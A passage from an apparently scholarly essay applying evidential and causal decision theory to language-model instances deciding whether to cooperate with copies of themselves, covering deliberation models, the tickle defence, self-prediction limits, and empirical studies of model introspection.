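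Brian Skyrms, another early causal decision theorist, built a mathematical model of such deliberation and found that it can get stuck. His agent has a credence about what she will finally do, though some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have one. She becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value. Skyrms also assumed that her act provides less evidence about the hidden state as she becomes surer of what she will do, and none once she is certain.

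Skyrms analysed Newcomb's problem, but we can adapt the model to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Let x be the agent's credence that she will cooperate, and let d be the difference between her credence that the copy cooperates if she does and her credence that it cooperates if she defects. As before, cooperating has the higher expected value when d is above 1/2. Suppose that

d = 3.2 × x × (1 − x)

so that d is 0.8 when she is undecided and 0 when she is certain. Then d equals 1/2 when x is about 0.19 or 0.81.

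- If x starts between these values, cooperating looks better and x rises to 0.81.
- If x starts above 0.81, defecting looks better and x falls to 0.81.
- If x starts below 0.19, defecting looks better and x falls to 0.

An agent who begins undecided therefore ends up about 81% sure that she will cooperate, and her act is still evidence about the copy. Skyrms's agent likewise ends up nearly sure that she will take one box.

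In 1984, Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide, so she avoids indecision late in her deliberation. He argued that she would end up taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that this is a new decision theory, because urgency isn't part of an agent's preferences about outcomes. Huttegger also finds it unclear why urgency should favour two boxes over one. The same doubt applies to our example, where an agent who is 81% sure that she will cooperate could end her indecision by cooperating.

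### Huttegger's model and its limits

Huttegger changes a different part of the model. In Skyrms's version, an act stops being informative only when the agent becomes sure of it. Huttegger argues that self-knowledge is separate from certainty about one's act, and that an agent can learn everything about her attitudes while remaining undecided. The earlier formulas support this separation for copies. An instance whose credences about p follow a Beta(0.09, 0.01) distribution is 90% sure that it will cooperate, yet its credence that its copy will cooperate is still 91 percentage points higher if it cooperates than if it defects.

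In Huttegger's model, the evidential link therefore weakens as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent currently expects to do. Suppose d starts at 0.8 in our example and shrinks by 10% with each round of thought. It first drops below 1/2 after the fifth round, when it reaches 0.47. Until then the agent becomes more inclined to cooperate, and afterwards more inclined to defect, until she is certain that she will. This happens even if the link never vanishes, as long as d stays below 1/2 for long enough.

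Huttegger allows that deliberation may not always weaken the link enough. If an agent believes that a predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover by thinking, she doesn't expect her credences, desires and decision rule to explain her choice fully. Huttegger says such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, and may end up taking one box.

Even when the link disappears completely, evidential and causal decision theory agree only in some problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the copy does, so an agent whose act carries no evidence about the copy will defect whatever she believes about it. In Sobel's popcorn problem, by contrast, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. He believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message when there is popcorn, and that he will go to buy some only if the message influences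 him. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn, so evidential decision theory recommends going. As he leans towards going, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look even better. By the end, he may be so confident that his act adds no further evidence, but he still goes, even though he had good reason to think the popcorn had sold out.

An instance can soundly infer its copy's leaning from its own. If it finds itself leaning towards cooperation because it hopes for mutual cooperation, the same weights and prompt may well produce the same leaning in its copy.

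Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, a problem in which each option looks worse as the agent becomes more inclined to take it. Death has told a woman in Damascus that he will come for her tomorrow, and he is good at predicting where she will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, which lowers her payoff by 1.

Let a be her credence that Death will be in Aleppo if she stays, and b her credence that he will be there if she flees. Staying is worth 10a and fleeing is worth 9 − 10b, so she is indifferent when a + b = 0.9. Khan supposes that deliberation moves a and b towards their average at the same rate, so their sum never changes and her starting credences determine where she ends up.

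- If a is 0.01 and b is 0.99, the sum is 1. Both credences move to 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and she becomes certain that she will stay.
- If a is 0.01 and b is 0.85, the sum is 0.86. Both credences move to 0.43, staying is worth 4.3 and fleeing 4.7, and she becomes certain that she will flee.

Under a sophisticated version of causal decision theory, she should flee with probability 0.474. Huttegger's model reaches that answer only if she starts at that probability with a + b equal to 0.9, or if the two parts of the process run at exactly the right relative speeds along a less direct path. Khan concludes that the model reconciles the two theories in Newcomb's problem but not in unstable problems like this one.

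Khan's method also shows why the twin prisoner's dilemma behaves like Newcomb's problem. With our payoffs, the two acts are equally good when d, the difference between the agent's two credences about the copy, is 1/2. Deliberation reduces d to zero, so defecting must eventually become the better act. Copies could face an unstable problem if they did best by choosing differently, for example if each had to pick one of two files to check and neither wanted to duplicate the other's work.

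### Written reasoning as a tickle

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An instance can read this text before it commits to an answer, so the text is a natural candidate for a tickle. It only has to screen off the answer from the weights, as the craving screened off smoking from the gene, and doesn't have to describe the underlying computation accurately. This is less demanding than asking a model to report its own tendencies, an ability that researchers have to measure.

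Return to the operator who tosses a fair coin to choose between two models, then runs two copies of the chosen one with separate seeds. Suppose that the cooperative model writes reasoning that favours cooperation with probability 0.9, and the uncooperative model does so with probability 0.1. Under either model, the answer agrees with the reasoning 99% of the time. The cooperative model's output probability is then

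p = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

and the uncooperative model's is 0.108.

Before writing anything, the instance has a credence of 0.5 in each model. Its credence that the copy cooperates is 0.892² + 0.108² = 0.807 if the instance itself cooperates, and 0.193 if it defects.

Now suppose that it writes reasoning that favours cooperation. Its credence that it runs on the cooperative model rises to 0.9, by the same use of Bayes' rule as before. The copy hasn't read this text and will write its own, so the instance's credence that the copy cooperates is

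0.9 × 0.892 + 0.1 × 0.108 = 0.814

This credence is the same whichever answer the instance then gives, because both models have a 0.99 probability of following reasoning that favours cooperation. The table also shows what happens if the reasoning favours defection.

| What the instance has written | Credence in the cooperative model | Copy cooperates if the instance does | Copy cooperates if the instance defects | Evidential decision theory recommends |
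|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.193 | Cooperating |
| Reasoning that favours cooperation | 0.9 | 0.814 | 0.814 | Defecting |
| Reasoning that favours defection | 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.186 | Defecting |

All of the instance's evidence about the copy now comes from its reasoning. The direction of that reasoning changes the instance's credence about the copy by 0.627, from 0.186 to 0.814. Before the instance had written anything, its answer would have changed that credence by slightly less, 0.614, because an answer occasionally contradicts the reasoning behind it. Once the reasoning is written, the answer doesn't change the credence at all. The instance still doesn't know which model it runs on, but its reasoning substitutes for that knowledge, as Eells hoped a metatickle would. Half-written reasoning would only partly screen off the answer, because the rest of the text could still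 reveal something about the weights.

The result depends on the two models being equally likely to follow their reasoning. The weights shape the reasoning and also determine how the network responds to it when producing the answer. Eells's argument allows only the influence that passes through the reasoning. The direct influence on the answer is an example of what worried Lewis.

Suppose that the uncooperative model talks itself out of cooperating at the last moment in 30% of the runs in which its reasoning had favoured cooperation. Nothing else in the example changes, so the cooperative model does this in only 1% of such runs. The uncooperative model's output probability falls to

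0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.079

An instance that has written reasoning in favour of cooperation is now 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 96.1% likely to cooperate. Its answer seems almost settled, but defecting would still be strong evidence about which model it runs on. Given that it defects, the odds in favour of the cooperative model are

(0.9 × 0.01) : (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.009 : 0.03

or 3 to 10. Its credence in the cooperative model would fall from 0.9 to 0.23, and its credence that the copy cooperates would be 0.23 × 0.892 + 0.77 × 0.079, or about 0.27. If it cooperates instead, its credence that the copy cooperates is about 0.83. Cooperating is therefore worth about 0.67 and defecting about 0.53, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating.

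An answer that is nearly settled adds little evidence on average, because the instance will probably give the answer it already expects. But under evidential decision theory, the instance compares both possible answers, and the unlikely one may be strong evidence. To find out whether its reasoning works as a tickle, the instance would need to know how often each model it might be running on departs from reasoning like its own, which it can't learn from being highly confident in its answer.

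If the copies share a seed and runtime conditions, the reasoning never screens off one copy's answer from the other's. Both copies give the same answer even in the rare runs where it contradicts the reasoning, which is the most extreme form of van Fraassen's case. Evidential decision theory therefore still recommends cooperating, no matter how settled the answer looks.

With separate seeds, an instance might write out the calculation in the table and conclude that, because its reasoning already favours cooperation, it can now safely defect. But that conclusion is also part of its reasoning, and its copy, which has the same weights, is just as likely to reach it. If the models often reasoned this way, their answers wouldn't follow their earlier reasoning 99% of the time, and the credence of 0.814 would be too high. The instance would have to re-estimate how likely its copy is to cooperate,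 counting the runs in which the copy also switches to defecting for this reason.

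## Predicting one's own output before choosing it

An instance can estimate how often its copy will switch to defecting only by estimating how often it would do so itself. To hold the shared causes fixed, it must predict its own output before choosing.

Suppose two copies share weights, prompt, seed and runtime conditions, and one of them somehow works out from these that it will cooperate. As before, A is its own cooperation and B is the other's. The first copy now has a credence of 1 in both, and cooperating is worth 1. To compare this with defecting, evidential decision theory needs P(B | not-A). Like the earlier ratio for copies with a known seed, this is 0 / 0, so defecting has no defined value.

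If the instance doesn't work out its output, it has some credence x in A, strictly between 0 and 1. As we found for copies with an unknown shared seed, cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 0. These values hold however close x is to 1, even at 0.999, because the outputs remain perfectly correlated. At 1, neither the correlation nor the value of defecting is defined. So there is no credence at which the shared causes screen off the copy's output and both options have a defined value.

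An instance still has to predict itself when copies have separate seeds. It can know that its probability p of choosing an option is 0.9 without knowing what it will choose, but p depends on how the model reasons about this choice, including how it reasons about p.

Another possible solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, as Hájek prefers in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. The instance could then have a credence in B given not-A even if not-A has probability zero, but it would still need to choose that credence. It is certain that its copy will cooperate and that the copies will match. If it supposes that it defects, it must give up one of these beliefs, and its unconditional credences don't determine which. Defecting is worth 2 if it keeps the first belief and 0 if it keeps the second.

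The difficulty also arises for a single agent. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky discusses Gary Drescher's example of an agent choosing among actions numbered from 1 upwards, each worth its own number. The agent knows that it always takes the best action and has already found that action 7 is worth 7. It then supposes that it takes action 6 and infers that action 6 must be worth at least 7. The inference is sound, but it contradicts the fact that action 6 is worth 6. Yudkowsky's remedy is to set the output directly in the causal graph without inferring anything about what produced it.

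### Whether a deliberating agent can have credences about its act

Some philosophers would object to x itself. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should have no credence about which option she will take while she is choosing among them. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this thesis. The weak one is that she doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong one is that she gives them no probabilities at all. The undefined ratio is a reason for evidential agents to accept the weak thesis, but it doesn't support the strong one.

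In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses bets to argue for the strong thesis. Suppose an agent prefers option a to option b, and someone offers her a bet that pays a stake if she takes a.

1. She can take a and the bet together, so she should accept any price up to the full stake.
2. If her credence is the rate at which she would bet, she must be certain that she will take a.
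3. Option b is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so it isn't something she can choose.
4. This would happen in every decision. Only the best options would ever be available, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

Levi regards credences about one's own options as useless for deliberation if they play no part in calculating expected values. He doesn't say that they are incoherent, and an agent could have them.

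Rabinowicz replies that credences and betting rates differ whenever the offer of a bet changes the probability of the event. Hájek gives the example of a man who is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, until he stands to win a million dollars if he does. Hájek also questions the third step. An agent may be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and until she finds out, the worse options remain serious possibilities. An ideal reasoner would see the answer immediately and so wouldn't deliberate. The instance, like an ordinary agent, may know that it will follow evidential decision theory before it has worked out which option to choose.

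Spohn argues more simply that an agent chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so she has no use for the probabilities of her own acts. Rabinowicz answers that they can at least help her decide which options deserve more thought. Copies have a more direct use for these probabilities, because when the reward for defecting against a cooperator was 10, the threshold for evidential cooperation depended on m, the instance's credence in its own cooperation as well as in its copy's.

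James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, disagrees with Levi more strongly. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, Joyce (2002) holds that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain that he takes such beliefs to be self-fulfilling. If an agent becomes sure that she will decide on an act, her certainty makes this true, so she may set aside earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think the dispute with Levi is largely about words. Levi would say that she forms an intention first and a belief afterwards, while Joyce counts the belief as part of the intention. Both accept that she still has to make the choice herself, even if she has evidence of her habits.

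*Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a similar point with an example in which neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them and predict that you will go, but predicting the walk is different from deciding to take it.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her own act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. This freedom doesn't extend to another instance's act. If nine of ten logged runs cooperated, an instance may refuse to treat the log as settling what it will do, but it can't dismiss the log as evidence about its copy, because it isn't making the copy's choice. Its own decision is also new evidence about the weights it shares with its copy, unless it already knows p, the probability that a run cooperates.

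Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, agrees that Hájek refutes some arguments for the view, but thinks he misses the best one. In her version, the idea is that a deliberating agent can't rationally accommodate evidence about what she is likely to do. A measurement of p would be such evidence.

### What the dispute means for the shared causes

The strong thesis spreads from an agent's own acts to everything she thinks they are correlated with. Rabinowicz gives the formula. If E is any event that depends on A in her credences, then

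P(A) = (P(E) − P(E | not-A)) / (P(E | A) − P(E | not-A))

In the two-model example, where E is the copy's cooperation, a credence of 0.5 in E and the conditional credences of 0.82 and 0.18 give P(A) = 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5. An instance with no credence about its own act must therefore have none about its copy's act. It can't have one about its weights either, because a credence of c in the cooperative model would give it a credence of 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c), or 0.1 + 0.8c, in its own cooperation.

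It couldn't use p either. Hájek points out that someone might learn the chance of one of her own options while she is still deliberating, and the Principal Principle would then require her credence to equal that chance. The strong thesis forbids her from having that credence. So if Spohn and Levi are right, an instance can't condition on its weights and prompt as screening off requires until it has finished choosing.

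Hájek takes these consequences as reasons to reject the thesis. He mentions a twin who will choose as you do, and a case in which you know that one of two agents is you but not which. In the second case, by symmetry, you would have to give up your credences about both agents. This case seems far-fetched for people, but two copies that have just received the same prompt may be in it.

Evidential decision theory could survive the strong thesis, because it uses only the probabilities of outcomes given acts. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent might have these and leave the probabilities of her acts blank. He warns, however, that the blanks can fill themselves in if she also has credences about her acts given the outcomes. For separately seeded copies in the two-model example, symmetry supplies the missing credences:

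- P(B) = 0.18 + 0.64 × P(A)
- P(A) = 0.18 + 0.64 × P(B)

The only solution is 0.5 for both. If the copies share everything, each equation becomes P(A) = P(B), which has infinitely many solutions. An instance in that situation can calculate that cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0 without having any credence about what it will do.

If we allow the instance credences about its own act, they will change as it deliberates, and we need to know what else should change. Joyce (2009) contrasts two policies in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. Under free updating, the agent holds fixed her credences about the hidden cause given each act. Under constrained updating, she holds fixed her credences about each act given the hidden cause, so her credence in an act stays within the range that the possible causes allow. His example is a brain lesion that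 makes people more willing to fire a gun and also makes them miss. Under free updating, a causal decision theorist deliberating about whether to shoot ends up with a credence of 0.6 that she will, compared with 0.4 under constrained updating.

We can apply both policies to an evidential instance in the two-model example, assuming that its credence in an act rises whenever that act looks better.

With free updating, the instance's credence in the cooperative model stays at 0.9 given cooperation and 0.1 given defection. Cooperating is therefore always worth 0.64 and defecting 0.36, and x rises to 1. The instance ends up certain that it will cooperate whichever model it runs on, although it is only 82% sure that its copy will, so it is not applying what it knows about the models to itself.

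With constrained updating, x has to stay between 0.1 and 0.9. Under either model p(1 − p) is 0.09, so the variance formula from earlier gives

r = 1 − 0.09 / (x(1 − x))

This is above 1/2, the threshold for cooperating, when x is between about 0.235 and 0.765. An instance that starts undecided becomes more inclined to cooperate until x reaches 0.765, where the increase stops. If it knows that p is 0.9, the range shrinks to a single value, so x is 0.9 whatever the instance is inclined to do, and it should defect.

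Joyce leans towards constrained updating but says he has no principled argument against free updating. There is such an argument for copies. Everything an instance thinks before it answers is part of a run of the model, and p is the frequency of an answer over all such runs. An instance that has been leaning towards cooperation therefore has no reason to think that runs like its own aren't already included in p.

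### Why a run cannot finish predicting itself

Even an instance that is entitled to a prediction may be unable to compute one. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) imagines a machine that predicts what people will do with 99% accuracy. If one of its subjects, Bob, sees that the machine gives an act a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and otherwise he does. The machine can predict Bob correctly only if he hasn't seen its prediction.

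The argument requires only a program that can use the predictor, and we can restate the argument for runs of a network with a fixed seed.

1. Suppose that a procedure f takes a complete description of any run, always finishes, and returns the run's output.
2. Build a run g that applies f to its own description and then gives the opposite answer.
3. If f returns "cooperate", g defects. If f returns "defect", g cooperates.
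4. Either way f is wrong about g, so no such procedure exists.

Askell notes that her argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Her argument doesn't rule out that a machine could predict g if g doesn't consult that machine.

Most instances would not act against a prediction of their own output, but even they can't get that prediction by simulating their whole run step by step. Suppose the run takes T steps. The simulation would take at least T steps and using its result at least one more, so the run would take at least T + 1 steps, a contradiction. The simulated instance would also have to simulate itself, and so on without end.

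A shortcut may exist in some cases. For example, if a model gives the same answer to every question about cooperation, an instance could notice this and correctly predict its own answer in a sentence. But there is no method that an instance could rely on for every choice it faces.

### A rule against certainty

Researchers who study agents that reason about their own source code have proposed using Bob's rebelliousness as a safeguard. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will take a certain act immediately takes a different one. If everything the agent proves is true, it will never find such a proof, because finding it would make the conclusion false, so it never has to apply the rule. As long as the agent gives zero credence only to what it has disproved, each option keeps some credence and 0 / 0 never arises.

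The rule leads an evidential agent to cooperate with copies that share all its inputs. The agent can prove that its output will match theirs but not what that output will be, so the correlation remains. The tickle defence fails for this agent because it can't conclude from its reasoning that its act is already settled.

The rule guarantees that the value of defecting is defined, but not that it is sensible. Suppose that the copies have separate seeds and the instance is 99.9% sure that it will cooperate. In the remaining 0.1%, it defects either because of an unlucky draw (a slip), in which case its copy almost certainly cooperates, or because it misjudged where its reasoning leads, in which case its copy almost certainly defects too. If slips account for nine tenths of that 0.1%, its credence that the copy cooperates given its own defection is about 0.9, and defecting is worth about 1.8.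 If they account for only one tenth, defecting is worth about 0.2. Cooperating is worth almost 1 in both cases, so the choice depends on how the instance divides the 0.1% between slips and misjudgments.

Another way to avoid certainty is to make the agent occasionally act at random. If the copies have separate seeds, this kind of uncertainty doesn't support cooperation, because an agent that was going to cooperate could then defect only through a random slip, which is no evidence about its copy's action.

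### Measuring p by sampling

An instance that can't predict its output by reasoning might use a tool to run its own weights. Suppose it runs the model 10,000 times on its prompt, with a fresh seed each time, and the model cooperates in 7,000 of the runs. The sampling error is about half a percentage point, so the runs give a precise estimate of p, the probability that the model cooperates on that prompt.

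But the model now has the result in its context, which the sampled runs didn't, so its prompt has changed. The figure of 0.7 applies to the old prompt, and the model may cooperate with quite a different probability on the new one.

This doesn't matter if only one of the copies has the result. The other still has the old prompt and cooperates with probability 0.7. The instance that has read the result can hold this probability fixed, which screens off its copy's output without requiring the instance to predict its own. Under evidential decision theory it should then defect, since defecting is worth 1.4 and cooperating 0.4.

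If both copies read the result, neither is in the situation that the tool measured. Let F(q) be the probability that the model cooperates after reading a report that it cooperates with probability q. The report is true of its readers only if

F(q) = q

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of F.

### Which reports stay true once read

Suppose an evidential agent has its own seed, never slips, believes the report and knows that its copy has read the same one. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent's act carries no further evidence about its copy, so it defects. Then F(q) is 0, and the report is false. A measurement of 0.7 that was accurate beforehand becomes wrong once both copies have read it.

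A report of 0 or 1 brings back the undefined ratio. Defecting has no defined value after a report of 1, and cooperating has none after a report of 0. The agent's choice then depends on a convention that evidential decision theory doesn't supply. If the agent takes the only option with a defined value, either report is self-fulfilling. If it follows a version of the chicken rule and takes the option the report gives probability 0, either report is self-defeating.

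A small error rate removes this ambiguity. Suppose that each copy has a probability e < 1/2 of doing the opposite of what it chose, and that the copies' errors are independent.

1. If the agent chooses to cooperate, it cooperates with probability 1 − e. If it chooses to defect, it cooperates with probability e. F(q) is therefore always e or 1 − e.
2. Reports of 0 and 1 are false, because F(q) is never 0 or 1.
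3. After any report strictly between 0 and 1, the agent chooses to defect, so F(q) = e.
4. The only true report is q = e.

With an error rate of 2%, a report of 0.98 leads both copies to choose defection, which lowers their probability of cooperating to 0.02. A report of 0.02 also leads them to choose defection, so it is true.

If the copies share a seed, they also share their errors, so their outputs stay correlated even when q is known. The agent chooses to cooperate after every report, and the only true report is 1 − e. The table compares the cases and also includes Bob's rule.

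| Agent | Probability of cooperating after a report strictly between 0 and 1 | True reports |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, no errors, takes the only option with a defined value | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Evidential, no errors, follows the chicken rule | 0 | None |
| Evidential, independent errors at rate e | e | e |
| Evidential, shared errors at rate e | 1 − e | 1 − e |
| Bob, who does the opposite | 0 if the report is at least 0.5, otherwise 1 | None |

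Reading the report is costly for separately seeded copies. When both cooperate with probability p, each can expect a payoff of

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p

If the copies cooperate 70% of the time before the report and 2% after it, each copy's expected payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.02.

An instance could reach the same result without a tool. Suppose it knows that both copies follow evidential decision theory, that they will reach the same recommendation, and that each independently fails to act on it with probability e. If the theory recommended cooperating, the instance could infer that p, the probability that the other copy cooperates, is 1 − e. But once it knew p, the theory would recommend defecting. If the theory recommends defecting, the instance infers that p is e, and the recommendation doesn't change. Defecting is therefore the only recommendation that the theory would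 still make after the instance learned what it recommends.

Evidential cooperation between separately seeded copies therefore requires that the instance has not finished working out what it will choose. Until it has, p might be e or 1 − e. The formula for constrained updating applies again, with e(1 − e) in place of 0.09. With an error rate of 2%, cooperating looks better while the instance's credence that it will cooperate is between about 4% and 96%. An instance could deliberate for a long time inside that range, and it would cooperate if it had to answer then.

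### Published predictions

Social scientists were already studying this problem in 1954. Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish an election forecast that stays correct after voters react to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked a similar question about economic forecasts. All three found that a correct public forecast exists if people's reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

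For a single probability, a true report exists if F is continuous. F(0) is at least 0 and F(1) is at most 1, so F(q) − q is zero or positive at q = 0 and zero or negative at q = 1. Since F is continuous, the difference must be zero for some q from 0 to 1, and a report of that q is true.

The theorem doesn't apply to Bob because his behaviour jumps at 50%. It may also not apply to an error-free evidential agent, whose behaviour can jump at 0 or 1. The chicken rule leaves no true report by creating such a jump. If the agent makes independent errors, its response may still jump at 0 or 1, but it has a fixed point anyway because it is constant in between.

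A network reads a report as text, so q can take only a limited number of values, and the continuity argument holds only approximately. Suppose that reports come in whole percentages and that raising the report by one point never changes F by more than d. Then there are two neighbouring reports between which F(q) − q goes from zero or above to zero or below, changing by at most d + 0.01. At least one of them is therefore wrong by no more than half that amount. If d is 0.03, some report is accurate to within two percentage points.

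Repeated sampling may or may not find a true report, meaning one that matches the cooperation rate it produces. Suppose a model cooperates less often the higher the reported rate q, with a probability of F(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q. The true report is 0.6. If the operator starts at 0.9 and replaces each report with the new measurement, the figures run 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on towards 0.6. With F(q) = 1 − q, the true report is 0.5, but an operator who starts at 0.7 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. A direct search over possible reports would find 0.5.

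A true report strictly between 0 and 1 also shows that the model doesn't respond to it the same way in every run. If the reported probability of cooperation is 0.6, a copy that believed it and followed evidential decision theory would defect, yet the model cooperates in 60% of runs. In some of those runs, the copy must disbelieve the report, follow a different theory or make a mistake.

When more than one report would be true, the operator's choice among them decides what the copies do. The first agent in the table would cooperate after a report of 1 and defect after a report of 0, so either report would be accurate. Each copy would get a payoff of 1 after the first report and 0 after the second.

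## What language models can predict about themselves and how they reason about copies

An operator can measure p by running a model thousands of times, but an instance that has to choose now usually can't, so it has to estimate p from what it can tell about itself. It has one advantage over someone who only has a file of the weights, because its answers about its own behaviour come from the same weights that would produce that behaviour. The network might therefore compute a little of what it would do and report the result.

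### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used hypothetical questions to test whether language models can predict their own outputs. In one kind of question, they asked a model to suppose it had to continue a list of animals and to give the second letter of its answer. They ran the same model on the list in a separate context and compared the prediction with what it wrote. They didn't let the model write out any reasoning before its prediction.

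Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. They were then fine-tuned on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets outside that training from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Each model predicted itself more accurately than a second model trained on the same facts about it. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. The advantage of self-prediction appears in both directions, so greater general ability can't explain it. Lack of data doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

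Binder and colleagues also compared whole distributions of answers, which comes closer to asking about p. Suppose a model names a cat in 60% of runs, a bear in 30% and a bat in 10%. If it is well calibrated, it should predict the second letter "a" in 70% of runs. On lists of animals, the average error of Llama's predictions fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on itself, while the outside predictor's error was 21.3. The training examples included only the model's most likely answer, not how likely it was. Llama improved less on other properties.

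But these frequencies match only across many runs. A single run predicts "a" or "e" without giving the 70% probability of "a". To estimate p this way, an instance would have to answer the same question repeatedly or have some access to the probabilities behind its answer. A model can therefore be well calibrated in this sense even if no instance has an estimate of p.

The trained models also failed to predict properties of long outputs. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its next word internally and then works out the property from it. This would explain why it can handle one word but not a whole review, which is too long to simulate in one pass through the network. A decision reached after several pages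 of reasoning also depends on a long output.

In two further tests, self-prediction training gave no clear benefit for problems like the twin prisoner's dilemma. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers, but GPT-4o predicted the same about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The training also did not clearly make models better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

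### Whether a model knows more than its siblings

A model resembles itself more than any other model does, so it may predict its own behaviour well just because its judgements about a question resemble that behaviour. A closely related model's judgements would resemble it too. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, which tested 21 open-weight models with no training in self-prediction.

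Researchers took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. They then calculated how closely each model's answers followed its own probabilities and those of every other model. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. After they accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers followed its own probabilities no more closely than they followed another model's. Some of the models differed only in the random weights from which training began, and each one's answers fitted the others' probabilities about as well as its own. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result.

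*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) offers the explanation that answers to such questions test a model's comprehension, while probabilities test its production. If so, an instance asked how it would act may draw on different knowledge than it would use when acting.

Song and colleagues point out that Binder's team trained its models to predict themselves and didn't control for similarity. They also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better than the ones they tested. But for an evidential agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma, only the accuracy of the estimate matters, whether it comes from introspection or from records of a sibling model.

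Factors outside the network help determine p. For example, the decoder applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network's only information about the temperature comes from the tokens the decoder picks.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer their temperature in this way. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second test, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). They did no better than chance, and were no more accurate about their own temperature than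 about that of other models.

Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it reveals a system's internal states more reliably than any process open to an outsider that takes as little computation. Work that Jack Lindsey first published in 2025 may meet this standard. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), he found that frontier models can detect concept vectors (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) when an experimenter injects them into the network. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) accepts that this demonstrates privileged access, although *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes the general question as still debated. Noticing a state of the current run would at best give an instance a tickle, not knowledge of p, which is a frequency over many runs.

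*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that eight smaller models had little ability to report interventions in their own computation. In all 94 trials with an intervention and all 96 without one, Qwen2.5-7B reported that nothing had changed. Its confidence still separated correct from incorrect reports somewhat better than chance, with a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one of the other seven models did better than chance, with a score of 0.587.

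### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

In several studies from 2026, researchers asked models directly for probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) gave models ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. Each model reasoned about a dilemma in writing ten times, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to the two actions. The model also predicted its eventual choice without any written reasoning. As a control, it answered the dilemma itself, also without written reasoning.

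GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned probabilities than its direct answers were, so the model partly predicted how reasoning would change its answers. Across the benchmark's four tasks, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance would produce about 2% of the time. This comparison is less strict than those of 2024 and 2025, because the outside predictors hadn't been trained on the target's behaviour and the analysis didn't control for similarity. The reasoned probabilities may also differ from p, because a model that concludes "80% for the first action" might pick that action every time.

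*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compares models' stated probabilities with counts of their actual outputs. In one of its nine tasks, a model sees a prompt and estimates how often its response would have a certain feature. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability of 0.92 that its code for a small programming problem would call one of several built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. If the true rate were 0.92, a count that low would occur about once in 5,000 sets of five. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it isn't typical. The model argued that one of the functions, max, was the usual choice for such problems, which is a fact about programmers in general.

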